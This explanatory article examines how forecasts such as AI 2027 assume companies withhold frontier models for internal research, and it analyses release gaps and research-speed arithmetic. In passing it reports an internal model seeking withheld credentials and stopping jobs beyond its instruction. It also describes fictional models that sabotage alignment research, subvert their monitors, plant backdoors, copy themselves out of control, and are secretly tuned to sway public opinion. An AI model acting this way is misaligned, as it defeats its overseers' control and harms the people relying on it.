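# Withheld frontier models and internal deployment as an assumption in AI scenarios

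## What does it mean for a company to keep its best model in-house?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and normally sell access to them through chat products and through interfaces that let other companies' software call the model. A company keeps its best model in-house when it has a working model more capable than any it sells and lets only its own staff use it.

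Many forecasts of advanced AI assume that the leading company will at some point deliberately keep its best model in-house and use it to build its successors. The assumption matters most in dated narrative scenarios, which describe the future of AI month by month and give specific figures so that readers can later check them against events. A scenario's author has to decide what the leading company releases, because that determines how much the company earns, how much computing power it has left for research, and how much rivals, governments and the public find out. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), for instance, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds its strongest model in January 2027 and uses it for AI research.

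### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next they post-train the base model, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Finally, they integrate it into a product with filters, a chat window and web access, deploy it, and continue to monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the phrase "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer, since developers keep updating a model with new data and partial retraining.

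Internal use comes first because a company's staff can start using a model before its training ends. Training yields snapshots, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and once a snapshot works, staff can run it on the company's own machines. Customers, unlike staff, have to wait until the company has built a product around the model, added safeguards against misuse and decided to open access. Anthropic, for example, put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use while it was still training the model (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Even a company that wanted to release a model the day it was ready would have to run it in-house first, if only to find out what the model can do.

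Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model, describes one such path in unusual detail. With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as staff judged a snapshot ready. Mythos Preview looked so strong during training that the company added a 24-hour review. During the review, a small group ran about a dozen kinds of test on the first deployable version, and nobody else could use it in tools that let a model act on company systems by itself. Research leaders read the findings and lifted the restriction, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

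Internal use was also the model's most informative test, because the worst behaviour turned up only after the review. On rare occasions, early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server. The review had missed the most worrying of these behaviours, partly because they appeared in long working sessions that a day of testing could not reproduce.

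On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it gave the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for use only in defensive cybersecurity. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

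### The terms, and an argument about one of them

Internal deployment means that a company puts a model it built to work in-house, with no outside access. Mythos Preview was in internal deployment until early April, although some outside testers and pilot users had early versions, and such exceptions are common. Sharing it with the software maintainers was restricted access, in which a company gives a model to chosen outside users without a general release. The launch of Fable 5 was external deployment, which makes a model available to customers or the public.

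Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" should cover. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available only to the organisation that develops them, and Meta uses nearly the same definition in a passage that Pistillo quotes. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that this definition is too narrow, because a model that writes a company's training code or generates data for its successor deserves the same scrutiny whether or not customers can also buy it. They therefore define internally deployed models by the sensitive tasks these models perform, and call the exclusive ones "unreleased models". Their definition makes sense for safety oversight, since the danger they have in mind comes from a model's access to the company's own systems.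 The exclusive sense is more useful for discussing withheld models, and "internal use" can cover models that are also on sale.

The model a company uses in-house may also differ from the one it sells, even when both come from the same training run. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which companies use for research. An internal system may also be allowed to read private code, write experimental code or start training runs on the developer's servers, which no customer's chatbot can do.

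The last term is the release gap, the distance between a company's best internal model and its best public one. It can be measured in time or in capability, and the length of time depends on which dates one picks. Partner access to Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its internal use began, and Fable 5, a newer model in the same class, went on general release nine weeks after that, or fifteen weeks in total. If the gap ends only when Mythos Preview itself goes on general release, these events give no end date.

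### Three claims that scenarios merge

Scenarios in which the leading company becomes secretive usually combine three claims: the company does not sell its best model, it uses that model mainly for AI research, and outsiders do not know what the model can do. In *AI 2027*, all three become true in the same month, but each can be true when the other two are false.

A company can keep its best model off the market without using it for AI research or hiding its abilities. In April 2026 customers could not buy Mythos Preview, but anyone could read more than 200 pages of Anthropic's test results for it. Anthropic's own staff used the model widely, so this case doesn't fully separate withholding a model from using it internally. If Anthropic had instead given every running copy to its partners for finding software flaws, its best model would still have been off the market, but no copies would have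 been used for AI research.

A company could sell its best model to everyone and publish full test results, yet run most copies for its own researchers. The model would then be used mostly in-house without being withheld. Real companies already combine sales with heavy research use, though that doesn't show what share of copies they run internally. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and another that Claude was taking a very active part in designing the next Claude. Customers could buy Claude models throughout this period.

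The third claim can be true of a product that anyone can buy. Fable 5.2, which followed Fable 5 later in 2026, has safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model answers many of the queries that trigger these safeguards. A customer who tests the product on those subjects may therefore be measuring a different model. Anthropic publishes scores for the version with the safeguards relaxed. Without those scores, outsiders would know little about what the model can do in these areas. Published scores also have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict what a model does in real use.

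The claims do tend to be true together. A released model produces user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, as Kwon and Casper observe, and a model kept in-house produces none of these. Withholding a model therefore makes outsiders more likely to be ignorant of it, but doesn't guarantee that they are, and evidence for one claim should not automatically count as evidence for another. For example, the launch of Fable 5 showed that a Mythos-class model was now on the market, but did not by itself show how much of Anthropic's research such models were doing.

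### Ways of holding a model back

A withheld model is a working model whose developer delays or declines general release, for whatever reason. In the mildest case, the company plans to sell the model but is still testing it or preparing the product. OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to Stix and colleagues. Restricted access goes further, because some outsiders get the model and others may never get it. Such restrictions can also be ongoing. For example, security teams can apply through a verification programme to use the advanced cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

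A company can also keep the full model and release a weaker or cheaper version. One method is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can retain much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it requires a stronger model. A company that sells only students therefore has a release gap for as long as it withholds the teacher. Another method is to sell the same model with extra safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, and Anthropic lifted those safeguards only in Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners.

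With that method, the gap in capability depends heavily on the subject. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a difference of only 0.7 points. For cybersecurity, it gives only the Mythos score, because Fable's safeguards are meant to restrict those abilities.

Indefinite withholding means that the company has no plan to release the model. Safe Superintelligence, whose stated aim is to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, comes closest to announcing this as a policy. Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds before then will very likely stay inside the company. From outside, indefinite withholding looks the same as a delay until the model is released. In April 2026, a reader could easily have taken Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview for a permanent retreat from the market, although Anthropic wrote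 at the time that it was developing the next general-access models and safeguards for them.

Secrecy about a model's existence is separate from all of these. A company can disclose a model it will never sell or hide one it plans to launch next month. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's remark, which a journalist reported in 2023, that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. A company can also keep only a model's full capabilities secret. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain limits knowledge of the withheld model's full capabilities to a small internal group and a few dozen US officials.

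### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures how much a model adds to research with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

The multiplier of 1.5 covers only better algorithms, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to greater computing power. If that split is right and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the multiplier speeds up overall AI progress by only about a quarter (half of 1.5 plus half of 1 is 1.25).

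The multiplier also includes everything that research involves, such as waiting for experiments to run, so it is far lower than the speed-up on any single task. At one point in the story, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of only 4, because coding was just one of the things holding research back. Figures from real companies need the same caution, since a fourfold gain in people's output is very different from a fourfold multiplier. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of 4x from Mythos Preview, but Anthropic concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one.

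Finally, the multiplier is a relative speed, and a high multiplier may not last. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year, and that AI then raises the multiplier to 100, so the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI-driven effort would reach them after roughly 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

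The definition doesn't require the company to keep the model to itself. For example, OpenBrain gets its multiplier of 1.5 from a model named Agent-1, which it starts selling soon afterwards.

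## How do published scenarios use the assumption?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells Agent-1 within months of building it, but a year later it builds Agent-2 and withholds it. Much of the plot does not depend on this decision, despite its prominence, because OpenBrain's models soon improve so quickly that even a company with an ordinary release schedule would be selling outdated ones.

### OpenBrain's releases, model by model

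Up to the point where the story splits into two endings, the sequence runs as follows.

| Model | In use at OpenBrain from | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Before late 2025 | On general sale by late 2025 |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | On general sale in early 2026 |
| Agent-1-mini | Not stated | On general sale in late 2026, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | No sale; a presentation to US officials in February |
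| Agent-3 | March 2027 | No sale; limited access for close allies in August |
| Agent-3-mini | Not stated | On general sale in July 2027, ten times cheaper than Agent-3 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Nothing, until a newspaper reveals it in October |

OpenBrain makes every release after Agent-0 in response to competitors. In early 2026 several rival models match or beat Agent-0, including one whose weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model) are free to download, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1. Late that year rivals seem to be catching up again, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini. In July 2027 the trailing American companies start selling models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and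 starts selling Agent-3-mini.

These events fit a policy of selling models just good enough to stay ahead of what others sell, though OpenBrain never states a release policy. When Agent-2 arrives, Agent-1-mini has only just restored the company's lead, so OpenBrain has no competitive pressure to sell Agent-2.

The table shows fewer public releases than Kokotajlo and colleagues expect. They think OpenBrain would release models more often than every eight months, but they leave out the incremental releases for brevity. Customers in early 2027 may therefore have an improved Agent-1. By then the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 can triple it. If customers have that version of Agent-1, OpenBrain is at first withholding only the improvement from double to triple.

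The gap soon grows, even if the delay in months stays the same. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 in January to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. At a multiplier of 3, a model that reaches customers three months late is nine months behind in ordinary algorithmic progress. At 50, the same delay would put it more than twelve years behind, if progress could continue at that rate. Three months of testing and product work would be enough to open this gap, even if nobody at OpenBrain decided to hide anything.

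### The October leak and the two endings

The public hears about Agent-4 roughly a month after OpenBrain builds it. In September the company finds signs that the model is sabotaging alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Agent-4 does better on some of this work when random noise disturbs it, as if it had been trying to do badly. Researchers write a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October.

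The newspaper's story also cites tests showing that Agent-4 is extremely capable with bioweapons and persuasion and could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies realise that the models they had seen were obsolete. The White House, which is also worried about OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally, and the question of selling it doesn't come up.

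In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. By December, leading members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders have expensive, restricted access, and almost all of them talk to it for hours a day. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) correctly shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from users. The danger comes instead from Agent-5's own goals. It gains power largely because so many people rely on its advice, and in 2030 its successor kills almost everyone.

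In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds a more transparent series called Safer, but withholds its best models from customers for months. In February 2028, Safer-3 is advising the president and OpenBrain's chief executive. In May, the company releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that it has secretly instructed to improve public sentiment about AI. Humans keep control in this ending, but a very small group holds most of it.

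The ending in which humanity dies is also the one in which everyone eventually gets the best model. Release alone would therefore not have saved anyone, but withholding the model wasn't safe either, since by the time of the release Agent-5 had already subverted the system of older models that was supposed to monitor it. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch.

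### Why Agent-2 stays inside

OpenBrain "responsibly" decides not to release Agent-2 yet, citing the danger. Its safety team has found that the model, if it escaped and wanted to survive, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The quotation marks around "responsibly" are in the original, as is a bracketed remark that the company in fact wants to focus on its own AI research.

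The danger that Agent-2 might escape is a weak reason to withhold it while using it heavily in-house. The thousands of copies doing OpenBrain's research could escape too, and they have far more access to the company's systems than a copy answering customers' questions. A stronger safety argument appears in February, when officials learn that Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies at once. Selling such a model could help criminals, but OpenBrain's stated worry in January is about what Agent-2 might do by itself.

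A footnote adds two more reasons. Post-training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so OpenBrain sees no particular reason to launch a product now. Companies also often take a few months between getting a model to work and releasing it, partly for red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. These are the most believable reasons in the passage, because they describe what companies already do. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The same delay would have kept Agent-2 off the market until July 2027, the month OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini.

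Routine delay explains only part of the withholding. In April OpenBrain expects to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, and in May it has no near-term plans to sell either model, mainly because it wants to use them for research. The choice also becomes harder to reverse. Because no customers will use Agent-3, the safety team puts less effort into the usual defences against misuse, which leaves the model unready to sell. In July OpenBrain instead sells a smaller model distilled from Agent-3, which needs so little compute that serving customers doesn't hold up internal work.

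In the story, OpenBrain starts limiting what it tells the public about its models' capabilities in early 2026, around the time it puts Agent-1 on sale and about a year before it withholds a model. Safety researchers had warned for years that companies might use their models to speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. OpenBrain cites its models' dangerous research ability as a reason not to inform the public.

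The decision to withhold Agent-2 also comes at the point where the forecast becomes much less certain. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, AI-assisted research starts to change those trends, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think AI could plausibly improve up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. In a November 2025 note, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Extending trends also can't predict what a company will choose to release, so that part of the story rests on judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario, and by comments from more than 100 people.

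### Who knows

OpenBrain restricts knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to 200 of its own people and 50 officials. The 200 are 140 who work on making models more capable, 25 in security, monitoring and control, 15 from the teams that assess dangerous capabilities, 10 alignment researchers and 10 executives. The story compares OpenBrain to a company with about 3,000 employees. If OpenBrain is that size, roughly one in fifteen employees knows the model's full capabilities.

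The officials include 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the government's cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The group includes no one from Congress. Several Chinese spies also have access, so in January 2027 the Chinese government knows more about America's best AI model than Congress does.

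The group grows over the year. OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council in February, and by May the president has seen an early version of Agent-3. In August the White House gives limited Agent-3 access to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Agent-3 is then a restricted-access model for these governments, but it is still withheld from everyone else.

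Of the scenario's figures, the count of 10 alignment researchers may matter most to the plot. Only these researchers and the models that help them are in a position to notice what is wrong with Agent-4, and in September their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers multiply the available expertise by five, and OpenBrain's leadership has enough proof to shut the model down only after they join.

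### If OpenBrain had sold Agent-2 in January

Suppose OpenBrain puts Agent-2 on general sale in January 2027. Customers use it over the internet and never get the weights. OpenBrain still uses Agent-2 for its own research and keeps Agent-3 and Agent-4 in-house.

In *AI 2027*, China would almost certainly still steal Agent-2 in February if OpenBrain had released it publicly. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the model from about 25 servers, each of which leaks about 4% of it, in under two hours, and this method doesn't depend on whether customers can use Agent-2. In mid-2026 Chinese leaders consider stealing Agent-1, which has been on sale for months, and they hesitate mainly because a better model might soon be worth stealing instead. They want the weights because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, could then run thousands of copies and train the model further,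 which a paying customer cannot do. If anything, a public launch would help the thieves, since OpenBrain would need to put the model on more servers.

If OpenBrain sold Agent-2, its lead over its American rivals would probably shrink. In early 2027 those rivals together have about two and a half times OpenBrain's computing power. Agent-2 is nearly as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments, so it would give them a much better research assistant than their own. OpenBrain could refuse to sell to direct competitors, and it would still have its own methods and a two-month head start on Agent-3. But it would also have to use some of its chips to serve customers. The decision to withhold Agent-2 affects the size of this lead more directly than it affects anything else that happens after January.

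The race with China depends much less on this assumption. DeepCent stole Agent-2 but has fewer chips than OpenBrain, so it is two months behind in August. If OpenBrain had used some of its chips to serve customers, DeepCent would be about as close, or closer, and OpenBrain's leaders could still argue in October that a pause would give China the lead.

If OpenBrain launched Agent-2 publicly, officials would know more about AI progress, but perhaps not for long. In May 2027 most politicians, government employees, academics and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few of them have access to OpenBrain's newest models and partly because the idea sounds like science fiction. After a public launch, congressional staff could try Agent-2, and British government evaluators would have tested it beforehand, since their agreement with OpenBrain covers models it deploys externally.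 Two months later, however, OpenBrain would have Agent-3 and most officials would be out of date again. Even the White House, which gets briefings throughout, is repeatedly surprised by the speed of progress that year, and better access wouldn't have prevented that.

In the original story, the public gets Agent-3-mini in July, and the shock is large because it is already better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Selling Agent-2 in January would bring part of that shock forward by about six months. It would do little to soften the shock in October, when people learn that Agent-4, a model only a month old, may be working against its makers, because Agent-4 would not have been on sale by then even under an ordinary release schedule.

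Those six months could still matter a lot for politics. In July 2027, rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. By October, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and many legislators want to stop it. If job losses and protests had started in the spring, Congress might have acted while the multiplier was still 4 rather than 50. This is speculative, but it is the best argument that withholding Agent-2 changes the ending.

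*AI 2027* would change more if OpenBrain sold none of these models but published full test results for each, including the signs of sabotage. OpenBrain would keep its lead, which comes mainly from its exclusive use of the models. But Congress, allied governments and the public would learn about Agent-2 in January and Agent-3 in the spring, and the whistleblower would have little left to reveal in October. Outsiders in the scenario are uninformed mainly because OpenBrain keeps its results secret.

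### If rivals had been closer

*AI 2027* begins with OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. If one of them had been only a month behind, it could have released something like Agent-2 by February or March. OpenBrain, which releases a model whenever rivals get close, would then have released Agent-2 too, and its own researchers would have had the model only weeks before the public.

However, if every leading company kept its best model for research, no competing product would appear, and even a close race would not pressure any of them to release. A scenario with several equal competitors therefore has to specify what all of them do, rather than assume that competition forces companies to release their models.

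### Five futures with different reasons

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it. In three of them, companies come to hold back their strongest models, but for reasons quite unlike OpenBrain's.

The "Take-off" scenario is closest to *AI 2027*. By 2027 the leading American company, FrontierAI, faces more demand for AI agents than its chips can comfortably serve. It decides not to release its latest model because customers would use up chips that its researchers want. Safety plays no part in the decision. FrontierAI tunes the model only for internal use, which lets it skip the time-consuming safeguards that a product would need. It has already raised the money to expand its data centres through 2028, and executives believe that private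 demonstrations will be enough to raise more.

FrontierAI does publish a model before the end of 2027. American officials fear that free Chinese models are becoming the world's default, so the company offers a free one whose weights anyone can download. It protects its secrets by training this model largely with publicly known methods, and saves its chips by leaving users to supply their own computers. The company claims the model is AGI, and the public is enthralled, but most people don't know it is already five months out of date. As with Agent-3-mini, people learn that AI has advanced a long way but can't see how much further the company has got.

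In "Diplomacy", governments cause most of the delay before release. In late 2025, companies are already doing research with versions of their models that lack safeguards, while their commercial departments push for releases and their safety teams urge caution. Around New Year 2027, FrontierAI believes its newest model is safe to sell and voluntarily gives it to a US government testing centre. The testers find that it could greatly speed up the creation of synthetic pathogens if someone got around its safeguards, and they ask the company to wait. FrontierAI gets conditional approval for a staged release in September, roughly nine months later. Although the release gap is long, the president and the testers know about the model throughout.

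The wait didn't prevent an accident. The model, called Nova, had built backdoors into FrontierAI's systems months earlier while helping engineers with cybersecurity. It didn't use them until the company had scaled it up to millions of users on less secure outside servers. When one user told it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, Nova used a backdoor to copy itself out of the company's control. The copies stole about $140,000 before the authorities shut them down. Nova created the weakness during internal use and exploited it after public release, so a rule that covered only one of those stages would have addressed only part of the problem.

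In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, but allow internal development to continue. Withholding therefore becomes a legal requirement for every company. EthosAI, a competitor known for its caution, had asked for the pause to cover internal models too, because it feared that people could lose control of a system during training. The governments reject that part because neither wants to risk falling behind. In one of the two endings, academic researchers and safety institutes outside the United States can't examine the systems they are trying to make safe, so they must test their ideas on older models that may not be clever enough to hide deception.

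"Arms Race" describes a future in which the best models become state secrets. In 2026 FrontierAI shows the National Security Council a model that has found unknown flaws in widely used software. The president starts a secret project with the three leading companies, in government data centres with no outside connections. Only 200 trusted employees and officials know about it. The companies tell their other staff vague lies and steer them towards product work. China soon discovers the project anyway, and European intelligence does later. By mid-2027 the public has noticed that the leading labs are releasing very little, and rumours spread that governments are keeping the advances for themselves.

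These futures are not independent evidence that companies will withhold their models. Özcan and colleagues published them three months after *AI 2027*, and the two works share some details. Both have an informed group of 200 people and Chinese spies who wait for a better model before stealing one. In both, human researchers propose ideas and learn that the AI has already tested them. Whether or not one borrowed from the other, both clearly came out of the same discussions among forecasters. The variety of reasons for withholding models is more informative than the number of futures, because it shows that the assumption doesn't depend on a company behaving as OpenBrain does.

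In the other two futures, companies keep selling their AI. In "The Plateau", a shortage of good data slows AI progress, and companies turn to products because making models bigger no longer helps much. In one of its endings, OmniAI, which normally lets anyone download its models, withholds part of a powerful one. It publishes the weights but not the software that makes the model a reliable agent, and outside developers quickly write their own. OmniAI also builds in protections against harmful retraining, but a research group breaks them within months.

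"Big AI" is the most useful contrast with *AI 2027*. Three American companies are closely matched, and researchers who change jobs spread secrets between them. The companies use AI agents heavily in-house, which speeds up their progress by 50% compared with 2024, about the same as the gain OpenBrain first gets from Agent-1 in *AI 2027*. Even so, they compete by selling agents. Training data from the internet is running out, and they need records of people using agents for real tasks, so they offer customers deep discounts in exchange for those records.

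Companies in "Take-off" have the same shortage of training data in 2026 and offer the same kind of discount. FrontierAI still withholds its latest model the following year, when serving customers strains its chip supply. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain instead pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and has its models produce much more data.

In "Big AI", companies sell their best models, but the future is still unsafe. In one ending, three companies become so important to the economy that they can threaten to withdraw their services whenever a government proposes a rule they dislike. The European Union weakens its data protection plans after such a threat. Its officials can use the companies' products as much as they like, and their dependence on those products gives the companies their power.

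## What does a company gain by using its best model for research first?

OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house mainly to use them for research. A model that writes code and designs experiments helps researchers find better training methods. Those methods produce a stronger successor, which helps the researchers even more. The company that starts this loop with the best model should therefore get the next model sooner than its rivals, and its lead should grow with each new model.

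Selling the model would give away some of this advantage. Rivals could use the model in their own research and train their own models on its outputs. In *AI 2027*, China could speed up its research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1. Kwon and Casper think real companies have the same incentive, because automating scarce expertise, including AI development, brings competitive advantages "too valuable to forego".

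### Six months with a better model

If half of AI progress comes from algorithms, a company with an AI R&D progress multiplier of m improves its models at about (m + 1)/2 times the normal speed, because AI speeds up only the algorithmic half.

Suppose two companies start level, but one has an internal model with a multiplier of 3, like Agent-2, and the other relies on a weaker public model with a multiplier of 1.5. The first moves at twice the normal speed and makes 12 months of normal progress in six months. The second moves at 1.25 times the normal speed and makes 7.5 months of normal progress in the same period, which leaves it 4.5 months of normal progress behind.

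The lead can grow faster once the leader starts using the successor model for research. Suppose the successor takes 12 months of normal progress to build and triples the normal speed of research. The leader, working at twice the normal speed, finishes it in six months. The rival, still at 1.25 times the normal speed, needs 9.6 months. In the 3.6 months between, the leader makes another 10.8 months of normal progress, so its lead grows from 4.5 months of normal progress to 10.8.

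These figures are based on the assumption that good ideas will stay as easy to find as before, but they will probably get harder to find. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, notes that faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If the human workforce grows only at its old rate, AI's help has to keep increasing to hold progress at the new speed. The leader would meet this problem first, so the rival would gain some ground.

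### What shrinks the lead

The example depends on the difference between 3 and 1.5, and several ordinary circumstances would narrow it.

| Situation over six months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has only a weaker public model (3 against 1.5) | 12 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Rival has its own, slightly weaker internal model (3 against 2.5) | 12 months | 10.5 months | 1.5 months |
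| Rival has an equally good model, bought or built (3 against 3) | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| Experiment compute holds both companies back (1.73 against 1.22) | 8.2 months | 6.7 months | 1.5 months |

A leader gains little by withholding its best model from a rival that already has a good internal model. If the rival's multiplier is already 2.5, the leader can lose at most the remaining 1.5 months by selling it a better model. A leader that judges its rivals by their public products could easily overestimate what it gains by withholding.

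Researchers need compute to test their ideas, however fast they work, so a shortage of compute lowers the multiplier. Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas economic model in which researchers' labour and experiment compute are about equally important. The multiplier is then the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers have to work nine times faster to produce a multiplier of 3, and 2.25 times faster to produce one of 1.5.

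The last row of the table keeps those two labour speed-ups but makes compute three times as important as labour. The multiplier then becomes the fourth root of the speed-up, and the lead falls by two-thirds, even though the leader's researchers are still four times as fast as the rival's.

Whether compute is really that important is an open question. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes an accidental test. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Teams quickly moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if a shortage of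 compute had been holding up experiments.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from speeding up further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

### Selling a model and using it too

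In the worked example, the leader makes 12 months of progress whether or not it sells the model. Withholding the model changes only how much progress the rival makes. The benefit of internal use is therefore separate from the benefit of withholding, and scenarios that treat them as one exaggerate the case for withholding.

In the example, withholding the model gains its maker at most 4.5 months, and only if a rival that bought the model would get as much from it as the maker does. That seems unlikely. To use the model for serious research, the rival would have to send its code and plans to a competitor's servers. The seller could also refuse to serve direct competitors, or charge them a lot. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A rival buying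 that much for 500 researchers would pay the seller $1.2 million a day.

A company can also use the model first and sell it later. If the leader in the example keeps its model in-house for three months, it makes six months of progress while the rival makes 3.75. If it then sells the model and the rival gets the full benefit, both move at the same speed and the leader stays 2.25 months ahead. It has half the six-month advantage after a delay no longer than many companies need for testing and product work anyway. (Some proposals would make companies wait before using a new model internally, which would reduce this head start.)

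Selling a model conflicts with using it for research when it is clearly better than anything rivals have in-house and those rivals would use it for their own research. The two also conflict when customers and researchers need the same chips, which depends on how much compute the company has. When rivals are close behind and chips are plentiful, a company loses very little by doing both.

### Distillation by rivals

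A rival can also distil a model by training its own on the model's answers to a very large number of questions. Unlike getting research help from the model, distillation moves the rival forward once without making its research faster. For example, it might reduce a company's lag from nine months to three.

A company that withholds its best model prevents rivals from distilling it, which means training their own models on its answers. If the best public model is six months old, followers who depend on distillation can only copy that older model. Distillation matters most to a company trying to stay well ahead of its followers, and much less against an equal competitor, because distillation alone can't take a rival past the model it copies.

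In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September). Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks in July, calling it a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

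An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a long delay before each release would set Chinese companies back considerably. Distillation is a plausible reason to withhold a model, but American companies have not found it decisive so far. The accusations concern models they were selling, and they kept selling their models afterwards.

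### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. These staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

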